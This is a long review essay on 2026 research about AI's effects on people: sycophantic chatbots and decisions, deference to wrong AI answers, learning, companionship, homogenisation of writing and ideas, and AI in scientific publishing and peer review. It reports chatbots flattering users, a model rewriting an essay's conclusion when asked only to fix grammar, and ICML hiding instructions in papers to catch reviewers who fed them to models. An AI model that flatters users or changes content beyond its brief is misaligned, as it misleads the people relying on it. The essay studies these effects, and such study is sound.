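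In the imagined conflicts, people who were not flattered were told they were in the wrong, as the forum had judged, so part of the difference may come from criticism making people more willing to apologise. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one in an experiment with 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, those who had talked with the sycophantic chatbot blamed the other person no more than those who had talked with the neutral one, and were no worse at seeing the other side.

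*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) is the best test of whether flattery makes decisions more extreme, and it includes people who got no AI advice. Its 1,500 participants each did ten tasks from a set of 30, such as investing money, forecasting the stock market or sharing money with a stranger. They all said which way they were leaning, and then some of them talked with a chatbot. The chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it.

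Yet the chatbot's advice left participants who had started out leaning in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no chat. Of 249 experts asked to predict the result, 82% expected the gap to widen. A much more sycophantic version of the chatbot narrowed the gap less, but still didn't leave people further apart than having no chat did.

Conlon and Schwardmann think people learned something from the chatbot and allowed for its flattery. Participants who used AI at least weekly converged more than the others, which fits that explanation. Advice also made people more accurate on questions with a correct answer. The result is strong evidence against the idea that sycophantic advice generally entrenches people. It applies better to money and forecasting than to quarrels or suspicions, where the chatbot may have few facts to add and has only the user's account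 of what happened.

Flattery is more dangerous when people mistake it for evidence. Suppose a man thinks there is a 50% chance that his colleagues are plotting against him, and he believes his chatbot would agree with him 80% of the time if they were and 20% of the time if they weren't. One agreement should raise his estimate to 80%, a second to 94% and a third to 98%. But if the chatbot agrees with whatever he suggests, its agreement is not evidence, and his estimate should stay at 50%.

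*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) tested this reasoning with a game in which people had to discover a hidden rule. A popular chatbot's ordinary replies made them more confident but no closer to finding the rule, much as seeing only examples that fitted their guess would. Warning people may help only partly. In the simulations in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), users who knew that a chatbot might be sycophantic became certain of something false much less often, but some still did. The simulated users were idealised reasoners, so the results don't show how common this is among real people.

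It is also unclear whether people want more flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 102 other models and found no trend towards greater sycophancy. But when Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people discuss a personal topic with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, 54.6% preferred the sycophantic one. People may want sympathy when they discuss their lives but information when they discuss money. They may also like the amount of flattery ordinary chatbots already provide without wanting more.

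### Following wrong answers

Some experiments test deference directly by having the AI give wrong answers. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known example of such a puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants could consult a version of ChatGPT that the researchers had set to give the correct answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others.

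| First experiment, 359 people | Puzzles answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No AI available | 45.8% |
| AI available and right | 71.0% |
| AI available and wrong | 31.5% |

Participants opened the AI chat on 53% of the puzzles. When they opened it and the AI was wrong, they gave its answer 80% of the time, which Shaw and Nave call "cognitive surrender". The 80% overstates the AI's effect, because many participants would have given the same tempting wrong answer without it. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points overall, including puzzles where participants didn't open the chat. If the chat had no effect unless they opened it, accuracy fell by about 27 points on the puzzles where they did (14.3 / 0.53).

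Correct advice helped more than wrong advice hurt. Across both kinds of puzzle, people with the AI that was wrong half the time got about 51% right, slightly more than those without it. They were also more confident, at 77 out of 100 compared with 65, and receiving more wrong answers didn't clearly reduce their confidence. In a later experiment, some participants earned money for correct answers and learned after each puzzle whether they were right. They rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others, but still followed it more often than not.

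Wharton Executive Education (2026) reports Shaw and Nave's broader argument that AI now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do. A test of seven trick questions can't establish that, especially since the researchers set up the AI to give the answers that people find tempting.

Whether people are persuaded by an unreliable AI assistant seems to depend heavily on whether they find out if its answers were right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran four experiments in which people discussed hard two-choice questions with an assistant that was always right, always wrong or right half the time. When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, a reliable assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and an unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% for the reliable assistant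 and 48% for the unreliable one, and the researchers concluded that the two were equally persuasive.

The questions were hard enough that students in a preliminary test got only 47% right, about the same as guessing. People who know a subject well would presumably spot a bad adviser sooner, but people often consult a chatbot because they don't know the subject. How soon they find out whether the advice was good also depends on the question. Someone who follows a bad recipe finds out the same evening, while the woman with the job offer may never learn how the other choice would have turned out.

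Participants also trusted the AI at first and became more sceptical only when they saw it fail. In the fourth experiment, which gave feedback, AI advisers persuaded people 83% of the time and human advisers 65%.

### Learning and lost skills

Students who do better work with AI but no better without it have gained nothing lasting, though AI hasn't necessarily harmed their learning. Researchers can show harm by testing students who have used AI, without letting them use it on the test, and finding that they do worse than classmates who never had it. To show that AI use erodes an existing skill, researchers also need to know how well people performed before they started using it.

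Few studies of AI in education provide strong evidence about cause and effect. Walker, Fesler and colleagues (2026), in a November review from Stanford, found 52 that did in a collection of 1,686 papers. Of the 868 newest papers, 201 used an experiment or a comparable design, and only 32 of these passed the reviewers' checks.

The review distinguishes between students who use AI to produce work and those who use it to learn. Students who used it to produce work were often worse off when they no longer had it. Brazilian undergraduates finished a presentation faster with AI but did worse on a surprise test of the concepts. In an American study, college students who mainly had AI draft their essays produced better ones, but the advantage disappeared when they next wrote unaided. After ChatGPT's release, users of an online maths platform spent less time on practice problems that were easy to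 paste into a chatbot than on problems with graphs. They then did relatively worse on the easy-to-paste kind in supervised tests.

Using AI to explain material or guide practice had mixed results. In several studies, students learned more, and some of those gains lasted between three days and a week. In others, they did no better than with ordinary materials. Students often enjoyed learning with AI more, even when they didn't learn more. Walker and colleagues found no evidence on whether any gains last beyond the short term.

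*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna et al., 2025), the best-known study in this area and one of the smallest, recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or neither. Only 18 returned for the final session, in which ChatGPT users had to write without it and people who had written unaided could use it. The ChatGPT group's brain activity showed weaker connections between regions. An easier task should produce less activity, so this need not be the sign of damage that many people have taken it for, and 18 people are far too few to establish a lasting effect.

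There is even less evidence that experienced professionals lose skills. Shaw and Nave cite a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in which doctors who used AI during endoscopy, an internal examination with a camera, became worse at diagnosis without it. This kind of loss matters most because a doctor who can no longer spot a problem unaided also can't tell when the AI has missed one.

### Companionship and dependence

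Few people tell pollsters that they use chatbots for company, but many more discuss personal problems with them. To study what happens when such conversations continue, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 Americans to discuss personal topics every other day for three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to use no chatbot.

By the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. The gap was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, than among people with the neutral chatbot. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than the neutral group (5.51 compared with 5.70), although they spent as much time with other people. The researchers attribute this to friends seeming less understanding than a chatbot that always understands. Both differences are small, at about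 0.2 standard deviations. They show the effect of flattery rather than of chatbot use in general, because both groups talked to a chatbot.

Heavy chatbot use and loneliness go together, but it is hard to tell which causes the other. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) summarises a four-week trial in which Fang and colleagues assigned people to different conditions of chatbot use and found no significant differences between the conditions. People who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, but they may have used it more because they were already lonely.

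The conversations Sharma and colleagues studied have the same ambiguity. Users who were strongly attached to Claude most often treated it as a substitute for a therapist or as a romantic partner. Most users who relied on it heavily had some support from other people, but about a quarter seemed to have no effective support. Without the chatbot, someone in that position might have called a friend, or might have had nobody to talk to.

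## Whether AI makes people's ideas more alike or only their wording

If many people take text and advice from the same few models, what they write, make or think could become more alike. Researchers call this homogenisation. A language model learns to predict likely continuations of a text, so it tends to produce common phrasings and ideas rather than rare ones, and the work of a person who accepts its suggestions becomes a little more typical. If hundreds of millions of people do this, each person's work might improve while the whole collection becomes less varied. The strongest version of the claim is that people eventually come to think more alike too.

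People who use the same words don't necessarily have the same ideas, though shared wording is often taken as evidence that they do. Two people can put one idea in different words, or reach opposite conclusions in nearly identical sentences. It helps to separate wording from stance (which side a text takes) and from ideas (the argument, plot or method it contains).

### How researchers measure likeness

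Consider three sentences about rent control:

- A: Rent control will help tenants.
- B: Rent control will hurt tenants.
- C: Capping rents protects people who lease their homes.

The simplest measure is word overlap. A and B share four of the six different words they use, while A and C share none. Researchers often turn each text into a list of numbers, such as how often each word appears, and compare the lists:

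cosine similarity = (*a* · *b*) ÷ (length of *a* × length of *b*)

cosine distance = 1 − cosine similarity

Here *a* · *b* means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results. For A and B, this gives 4 ÷ (√5 × √5), or 0.8, so their distance is 0.2. For A and C, the distance is 1. By this measure, the sentences that disagree are closer together than the ones that agree.

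Embeddings are meant to fix this. An embedding model turns each text into a list of hundreds of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. In an invented example with two numbers per text, if A became (3, 4) and C became (4, 3), their cosine similarity would be 24 ÷ 25, or 0.96, and their cosine distance would be 0.04. But embeddings can still place A and B close together because both are about rent control, so a study of stance needs a person or another model to classify each text.

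The similarity between embeddings also depends on text length. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, measured how similar 20,000 long Reddit comments were using only the first 10 words of each, then the first 150. With one embedding model, the average similarity rose from 0.904 to 0.968, although the authors and topics were the same. That rise was eight times as large as a change Liu had earlier reported as a sign that conservative discussion became more uniform after ChatGPT's release. When the researchers replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, they still found 81% of the supposed difference between conservatives and liberals.

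Text length barely affected the similarity scores from one embedding model trained to compare sentences, but it strongly affected those from another of the same type. Liu and Shu also reviewed 31 studies of homogenisation, 12 of which followed texts over time. They couldn't confirm that any of the 12 had adjusted its similarity scores for length. Posts on a forum could therefore appear to grow more alike just because members started writing longer ones.

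### Wording

The clearest evidence of a shared influence on wording comes from speech, because people can't paste a chatbot's words into an unscripted conversation. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) now covers 824,634 podcast episodes, with data extended to April 2026. It compares the use of "delve", a word early ChatGPT models used heavily, with that of a mix of other words whose use had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release.

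| Podcasts | Use of "delve" 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release, compared with the expected level | In the last six months of data |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| All subjects | +9% | −35% |

Use of the word fell again once people knew it as a sign of AI text, as it did in research abstracts. OpenAI's newer models also stopped overusing it. Other words, including "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", have stayed more common. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT overused most, 28 became more frequent in science and technology podcasts, though the increase was statistically clear for only 13.

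Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". Afterwards, people described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%, and only 3% of them had noticed the pattern. People pick up words from human partners to a similar degree, and the main difference is that a chatbot has so many partners at once. The final test came only minutes after the game, so it doesn't show how long the habit lasts.

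People may add a new favourite word to the ones they already use, so its spread doesn't by itself make language less varied. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, measured variety more directly in studies covering more than 880,000 texts. They scored Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts for writing complexity, then tracked how much the scores varied from text to text each month. After ChatGPT's release, the variation fell in all three collections. It had already been falling in the abstracts, where the decline became nearly three times as steep.

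More AI-written text in one month predicted less variation later among the stories and abstracts, but not clearly among the news articles. Editors may have preserved the variation in the news articles, or house style may already have made them alike. To test whether AI caused the drop, the researchers had three models polish 2,000 stories and abstracts written before ChatGPT. Variation in complexity usually fell by a fifth to a half, though it seemed to rise with one combination of model and instruction.

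The polished texts kept most of their meaning but lost some clues about their authors. Sourati and colleagues trained software to guess authors' age, politics, personality and other traits from their writing, and it was less accurate on the polished versions. Its errors were also skewed; for example, it more often mistook Republicans for Democrats and younger authors for older ones. Readers could therefore lose information about who is writing even if the arguments stay the same.

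The claim that AI makes writing more alike is too general, even for wording. In *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) analysed all 14,262 papers published since 1982 at CHI, a large conference on how people use computers, and found that the papers' vocabulary has become more varied in recent years. Papers did begin to share more phrases in 2021, before ChatGPT was released, but this increase had disappeared by 2026. These findings and those of Sourati's team can both be right, because Sourati's team measured differences in complexity between texts, while Kosch and colleagues mainly measured the range of words.

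How far writers converge should also depend on how hard they try to sound like the model. In *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026) describe this mathematically. In the simplest version, each writer eventually settles on a mixture:

settled style = (1 − *λ*) × preferred style + *λ* × model's style

The number *λ* runs from 0, for a writer who ignores the model, to 1, for one who copies it. Suppose two writers would naturally use semicolons in 10% and 30% of their sentences, and the model uses them in 50%. If *λ* is 0.5, the writers settle at 30% and 40%, so the gap between them halves from 20 points to 10. If the developer keeps retraining the model on what these two write, the model drifts down to 20% and the writers to 15% and 25%. Retraining changes the style they share but leaves the gap at 10 points.

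An AI model personalised to each writer can preserve more of the differences between them. Thejaswi and colleagues also point out that some convergence is useful, because shared conventions make writing easier to read. Their mathematical model describes only style, and nobody has measured *λ* for real writers.

### Stance

Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write without AI and let the other 55 use a small OpenAI model however they liked. Of those 55, 28 had it generate less than 40% of their text, if any, and the other 27 relied on it heavily. The researchers then used GPT-4o to classify each essay's answer as yes, no or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people who wrote without AI. This increase is relative, so if 40% of the unaided essays had been neutral,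 about 68% of the heavy users' essays would have been.

This contrast isn't fully randomised, because participants chose how heavily to use the tool. People with no firm view on money and happiness may have been more willing to let AI write the essay, and might have written a neutral one anyway. Comparing all 55 people who had access with all 45 who didn't would avoid this problem. If the light users took sides as often as the control group, that comparison would show an increase of about 34% instead of 69%, which would be hard to distinguish from chance with only 100 people.

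A person may also write a neutral essay without becoming neutral. Heavy users said their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, yet they were as satisfied with the result as other participants. Some may have handed in an essay that didn't express their opinion. Jakesch and colleagues found that writing with a one-sided assistant can also shift people's opinions, but the essay experiment didn't establish that its participants' opinions had shifted.

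A second comparison avoids self-selection. In 2021, before ChatGPT, 86 university students drafted essays about self-driving cars, received comments from an expert and revised their drafts. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and comments to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The students' revisions were small and moved their essays in different directions on a map of the essays' embeddings. The models' revisions were larger and mostly moved the essays in the same direction, into an area where no student's essay had been.

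Some of the models' edits changed an essay's conclusion. One student wrote that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". Asked to correct only the grammar, Anthropic's model dropped the "perhaps" and added "until we can implement them efficiently". Edits tended to make the essays more favourable to the cars, while heavy AI use had made the essays on money more neutral. AI doesn't always pull people towards the middle, and the direction seems to depend on the subject.

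The comparison shows how models change a draft when nobody reviews the changes. A student working with AI could reject the new conclusion, though a busy one might not notice it. The distance on the map also probably overstates the change in meaning, because embeddings also reflect style and length, and the models were sometimes instructed to expand the essays.

### Ideas

Wording and ideas are easier to separate in computer code than in prose. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) studied 61,565 programs submitted between 2019 and mid-2026 to 285 contests on Kaggle, a platform where contestants compete to make the best predictions from the same data.

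A small detail of these programs shows how strongly code can converge. Programs that use chance, for example to divide data at random, can start from a number called a seed, so that anyone who runs them again gets the same result. Almost any number will do. Many programmers choose 42, a joke from Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, and AI assistants appear to have picked up the habit. When ChatGPT came out, about 42% of the submissions that set a seed used 42. By May 2026, 91.9% did. The share had been rising by 0.3 percentage points a month before the release and rose by about 1.2 afterwards. (The paper's text gives the later rate as 0.92, but in its regression that is the amount by which the rate increased.)

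Two contestants can both choose 42 and still solve the problem in completely different ways, so Burtch compared whole programs using two measures. One is based on the literal code and gives extra weight to rarer terms. The other is based on embeddings designed to capture what the code does. He checked both on 25 test programs that combined five methods with five ways of naming variables.

| Pair of test programs | Distance in wording | Distance in approach |
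|---|---|---|
| Same method, different names | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| Different methods, same names | 0.10 | 0.27 |

The measures distinguished the two kinds of difference perfectly in this test. In the real contests, submissions became more alike in wording after ChatGPT's release, with the average distance between them falling by about 0.07 from a starting level of 0.78 by May 2026. Burtch found no significant change in approach. The same was true among contestants who had been competing since before ChatGPT, so an influx of beginners who rely on AI can't explain the result. Variable names, libraries and routines for loading data converged, but the choice of machine-learning algorithm did not.

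But approaches may still have become somewhat more alike, since finding no significant change doesn't show that they stayed equally varied. The 95% range for the change in trend runs from a slight increase in distance to a fall of 0.0021 a month, which would be faster than the fall for wording. Contests with more AI-written comments in their code also had somewhat more similar approaches, though this link was about half as strong as the one for wording.

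Liu and Shu's findings give another reason for caution about Burtch's result. Before comparing programs, Burtch subtracted the average embedding from each program's embedding and rescaled the resulting vectors to the same length. This corrects for embeddings that all point in roughly the same direction, but Liu and Shu show that it can hide or even reverse a real effect when one group's texts are more typical than the other's. Burtch's second measure, which counts how many independent ways the programs in a contest vary, doesn't involve rescaling and also shows no narrowing of approach. That makes his conclusion more credible, although neither measure adjusts for code length.

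Earlier evidence from fiction points the other way. In 2024, Doshi and Hauser published an experiment in which some people wrote a short story unaided and others could first see story ideas from a model. The ideas made the stories better but more alike. Among writers who saw one idea, similarity rose by 0.56 standard deviations. Liu and Shu reanalysed the 293 stories with three other embedding models and still found increases of 0.29 to 0.50 standard deviations. When they centred and rescaled the embeddings, as Burtch had done, the same stories wrongly appeared to have become more varied.

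Because Doshi and Hauser randomly assigned which writers had access to AI ideas, their experiment is better evidence of causation than the trend in coding contests. It is less clear whether the stories shared ideas or only phrasing, since embeddings reflect both. But the writers received a plot idea rather than help with their sentences, so some similarity in content is to be expected.

Models' own ideas are less varied than people's. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compared them in five datasets, including new uses for everyday objects and business ideas for reducing waste. The models' ideas were more alike in every dataset, though the gap ranged from small to very large. The models were GPT-3 and GPT-4, so the size of the gap may have changed since.

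Losing variety matters less if the missing ideas are bad ones. *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* (2026) looks at human responses in areas that AI's answers rarely cover, and argues that some of these responses are good. Losing such ideas might matter to a society that relies on people trying different things, even if it doesn't matter to a company that wants one workable product idea.

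### Choices people keep and choices they hand over

Burtch suggests an explanation that could fit both the contests and the stories. People tell an AI assistant what they care about and leave the rest to it, so the choices they delegate converge on the model's defaults while the ones they keep stay varied. For example, a contestant might ask for a particular algorithm without mentioning the random seed, which the model then sets to 42. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) also treats homogenisation as depending on how people and AI divide the work, particularly which stage the person keeps.

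If the explanation is right, the same tool will narrow people's work when they delegate the substance and leave it varied when they don't. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) measured how much essays varied in meaning, with higher scores for more variety. Essays by people using an ordinary chatbot scored 0.188 and essays by people writing unaided scored 0.179, so access to a chatbot didn't make people's essays more alike. Essays written entirely by AI were much more alike, scoring only 0.065.

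A larger trial gave a similar result for business ideas. In *Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?*, Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues (2026) asked 1,053 first-year students to recommend ways for their university to sell more merchandise to alumni. Some had access to ChatGPT, and some received brief training in reasoning about causes. Access to ChatGPT raised scores from about 2.1 to 2.9 out of 5 and led to more ideas per answer, but it left the diversity of ideas largely unchanged. The training made ideas more diverse, with or without ChatGPT.

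Asirvatham and colleagues think the students went on using the skill themselves instead of delegating the task, although they didn't observe how the students worked. Several of the researchers worked for OpenAI. The trial randomised whole classes, and only 13 of them, so it could have missed a modest loss of diversity. Because the raters tended to mark down unusual answers, students had little to gain from giving them.

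The table sets out what people left to AI in each case and what happened to the variety of their work.

| Work | What people left to AI | What happened to variety |
|---|---|---|
| Coding contests | Probably seeds, names and routine steps | Wording converged; no clear change in approach |
| Short stories | A starting idea | Stories became more alike |
| Essays on money, light users | Advice and information, or little text | Essays resembled unaided ones |
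| Essays on money, heavy users | Much of the text | Essays clustered together and more were neutral |
| Essays written entirely by AI | Everything | Far less variety in meaning |
| Merchandise recommendations | Unknown | Diversity of ideas largely unchanged |

This pattern supports the explanation but doesn't establish it. None of these studies randomly assigned people to make one choice themselves and delegate another. In the coding contests, Burtch didn't see what contestants had asked their assistants to do. He inferred that they had delegated the routine parts, which are also the parts that converged, so the argument is partly circular. A better test would be to tell some contestants to choose a method before opening the assistant and others to let it choose, then compare the variety of methods between the groups.

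Incentives could explain some of the same results. Kaggle contestants win by beating others, so they have a reason to look for an unusual method but gain nothing from an unusual seed. In routine office programming, where a developer only needs the program to work, approaches might converge even if developers delegated no more to AI than contestants do. Burtch expects more convergence in such settings.

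Talking to a chatbot can make people's decisions more alike even when they make every decision themselves. This happened in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, especially when the chatbot supplied more objective facts. People who learn the same facts have good reason to reach similar conclusions, so some of this similarity comes from being better informed. Convergence becomes a problem when the shared information is wrong or the question has no correct answer.

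*The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) predicts that behaviour will converge most where a few models dominate, their advice is similar and users have little access to other expertise. By that account, people who ask a chatbot about an unfamiliar illness should converge more than experienced programmers choosing an algorithm.

People may also begin to delegate substance as well as details. A developer who trusts an agent to fix a bug may not care which method it uses, and one who expects the agent to choose better may let it decide the whole approach. If people hand over whole tasks more often than they did in Shao and colleagues' data, Burtch's explanation implies that ideas will start to become more alike in places where only wording has so far.

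## What AI has changed in science and publishing

Science keeps better records than most institutions. Papers are dated, some conferences publish their reviews, and a few have run experiments on their own procedures. These records let researchers separate three kinds of change: in output (how much scientists write and how they write it), in rules (how journals, conferences and employers handle that output), and in what science accepts as true or important. If a journal receives twice as many papers and starts asking authors to disclose their use of AI, its workload and rules have changed, but it may still publish the findings it would have published without AI.

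### Choosing a topic

AI can affect which questions scientists choose to study, because it suits some better than others. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in six natural sciences. It used a language model to identify, from titles and abstracts, 310,957 papers that used AI as a research method. A paper would count if a biologist trained a neural network to find tumours in scans, but not if she only had ChatGPT polish her prose.

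Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. They also became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. The advantage remained among scientists with similar early careers, but comparing them this way can't account for everything that leads someone to take up AI, such as ambition or a well-equipped laboratory.

The researchers then turned each paper into an embedding and measured how wide a range of topics random batches of papers covered. The range was 4.63% smaller for batches of AI papers than for batches of other papers, and AI papers were narrower in more than 70% of about 200 subfields. Scientists who built on AI papers also engaged with one another's work 22% less.

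The 4.63% figure compares AI papers with other papers, so it doesn't measure how much science as a whole has narrowed. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, and if scientists wrote them in addition to their usual work, the range of topics could have grown. Science narrows only if AI projects replace more varied ones. That might happen because, according to Hao and colleagues, AI research gathers where data are plentiful. A scientist choosing between a well-documented protein family and an obscure one would then have a new reason to choose the first.

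Most of their evidence also predates chatbots. The most common methods included older forms of machine learning, and the researchers call their results for generative AI preliminary. The effect could grow as more scientists use AI. *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026) cites an estimate that AI-related publications in the natural sciences rose by more than a quarter in 2025, to about 80,000.

*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) seems to conflict with this result. It associates AI use with more novel papers and more citations, especially when researchers adapt AI to the problems of their own field. Both results could be right, since each paper can combine ideas in a new way while the papers as a group concentrate on the same few datasets.

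### Writing the paper

Liang and colleagues produced the most widely cited estimates of AI-assisted text by applying their word-frequency method to more than a million papers. Kosch and colleagues report that up to 22% of computer science papers showed signs of AI modification by late 2024, with higher rates among first authors who often post preprints (papers made public before peer review). Jedlička puts the figure for mathematics at about 9%. These estimates are two years old, and the shares are probably higher today.

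Few authors disclose that they used AI. According to the library of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, a manual check of 200 computer science papers found that two of them (1%) disclosed it. If 22% of the 200 had contained AI-modified text, about 44 papers would have had AI use to disclose.

AI-assisted wording doesn't show that AI did any of the research. Many authors use AI only to correct their English, although models asked to fix grammar sometimes change an essay's conclusion too. Some changes in scientific prose also began before chatbots. Kosch and colleagues found that papers at the CHI conference had started becoming harder to read before today's AI tools were available, though AI may have accelerated the shift.

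Authors also use AI to find mistakes in their papers. Google has offered free automated feedback to people submitting to several conferences. *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of authors who used the tool at the International Conference on Machine Learning. Among respondents with theoretical results, 35.4% said the tool had found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix. Among those with experimental results, 31% said it had led them to run new experiments. Satisfied users may have been more likely to answer, and the announcement comes partly from Google. But if even some of these reports are accurate, AI has changed the claims in some papers by correcting errors.

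### More papers, and perhaps worse ones

The number of papers has risen very quickly, above all in computer science.

| Where authors submitted | Earlier | Later | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv, the largest preprint server, in one month | 20,569 (September 2024) | 40,363 (September 2026) | 2.0 times |
| ICML | 6,538 (2023) | 24,661 (2026) | 3.8 times |
| CHI | 3,182 (2023) | 6,730 (2026) | 2.1 times |
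| ICLR, another machine-learning conference | 20,000 (2026) | 60,000 (2027) | 3.0 times |
| STOC, a leading theoretical computer science conference | about 800 (2026) | 1,665 (2027) | 2.1 times |

Submissions to arXiv were already growing before chatbots. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), arXiv's own account, reports 9,869 submissions in September 2016. Submissions doubled in the eight years to 2024, growing about 10% a year. At that rate, arXiv would have received roughly 25,000 in September 2026. It received 40,363, over 15,000 more than that growth would explain.

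AI tools are the most likely cause of the rise in submissions, but interest in AI as a subject has also grown. Avasthi (2026) reports that submissions to arXiv's AI category rose more than sixfold in two years. That figure doesn't separate careful human-written papers about chatbots from papers written by chatbots. Growth in theoretical computer science is harder to explain by interest in AI. STOC's programme committee reports that two other theory conferences, SODA and ITCS, received 50% and 66% more submissions than a year earlier.

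There is less evidence that quality has fallen. STOC's committee expects many more mediocre submissions, because AI lets people write papers without understanding the problem or the field. Its members know the field well, but this is still a prediction.

For *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs* (2026), Shah searched ICLR 2027 submissions and arXiv papers for leftover instructions to replace invented results with real ones, then checked the matches by hand. One paper described every value in its tables as a "simulated placeholder". Others had blanks where results should have been. Shah lists 20 papers from ICLR and 10 from arXiv, and warns that such statements don't establish whether AI was involved or whether anyone meant to mislead. Twenty papers out of 60,000 are also weak evidence about the average submission. A better test of quality would have experts score random samples of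 old and new submissions without knowing which were which.

### Reviewing the paper

Many researchers now use AI to review papers submitted to conferences. The ICLR 2026 conference forbade reviewers to generate reviews with AI, but the detector Pangram classified 21% of about 75,000 reviews as AI-generated and found signs of AI editing or partial drafting in another 39%.

Abdulhai and colleagues compared 18,000 of these reviews, covering 9,000 papers about language models. Each paper had one review that Pangram classified as entirely human-written and one as entirely AI-generated. The average score was 4.43 in the AI reviews and 4.13 in the human ones. In their abstract, they call the difference "a full point", but the averages differ by only 0.3 points on a ten-point scale. The two kinds of review differed more in what they commented on.

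| Comment in the review | More common in | By how much |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity as a weakness | Human reviews | 58% |
| Clarity as a strength | Human reviews | 32% |
| Relevance of the research | Human reviews | 32% |
| Reproducibility | AI reviews | 136% |
| Scalability | AI reviews | 84% |

Comparing two reviews of the same paper removes differences between papers but not between reviewers. Reviewers with little time or expertise might both score papers generously and have AI write their reviews, in which case they would have given the same high scores without AI. This explains differences in the criteria that reviews discuss less well, because a model that wrote an entire review probably also determined most of what the review discussed.

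Separating the two explanations requires assigning AI use at random. Kim, Deng and colleagues came close to this at ICML 2026, in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026). Among reviewers willing to work under either of two rules, they randomly assigned 1,008 to a strict rule that banned language models and 912 to a permissive one. The permissive rule let reviewers use a model to understand the paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review.

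They then compared scores for 940 papers that had reviewers from both groups. The average difference was 0.002 points on a scale from 1 to 6, with a 95% range from −0.067 to 0.071. They also randomly moved 1,686 papers from the permissive rule to the strict one. ICML accepted 27.0% of these and 26.5% of the papers that stayed under the permissive rule. Reviews under the permissive rule were 5.5 to 7% longer.

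This is good evidence that allowing limited help from AI doesn't make reviewers more lenient. It is weaker evidence about AI use itself, because many reviewers ignored their instructions. Pangram classed 48.2% of reviews as human-written under the strict rule and 35.4% under the permissive one, so the choice of rule changed AI involvement in only about 13% of reviews. If the rule affected scores only through those reviews, dividing the score difference between the two rules by 0.128 puts the effect of AI involvement at about 0.02 points, with a range from roughly −0.5 to 0.6. The gap at ICLR would be about 0.15 points on ICML's shorter scale, well within that range. So the experiment can't rule out that AI caused the higher scores at ICLR, especially since most of the AI use that the permissive rule added was probably light editing rather than whole reviews.

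In a survey after the experiment, 22.5% of responding reviewers under the strict rule admitted using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive rule admitted at least one forbidden use. They often blamed their workload or uncertainty about where the limits were, which suggests why bans fail.

ICML also hid instructions in the papers it sent to reviewers under the strict rule, so that a model given the file would put two unusual phrases in its review. This caught 398 reviewers who had papers of their own under consideration, and ICML rejected 497 of those papers as a penalty, regardless of the quality of the research.

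### New rules

On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. Boboris calls the limit a "stopgap" while arXiv works out good practice and improves its moderation. Before AI, the time it took to write a paper limited how many one person could submit, and volunteer moderators had to deal only with the few people who submitted far more than that. September's submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

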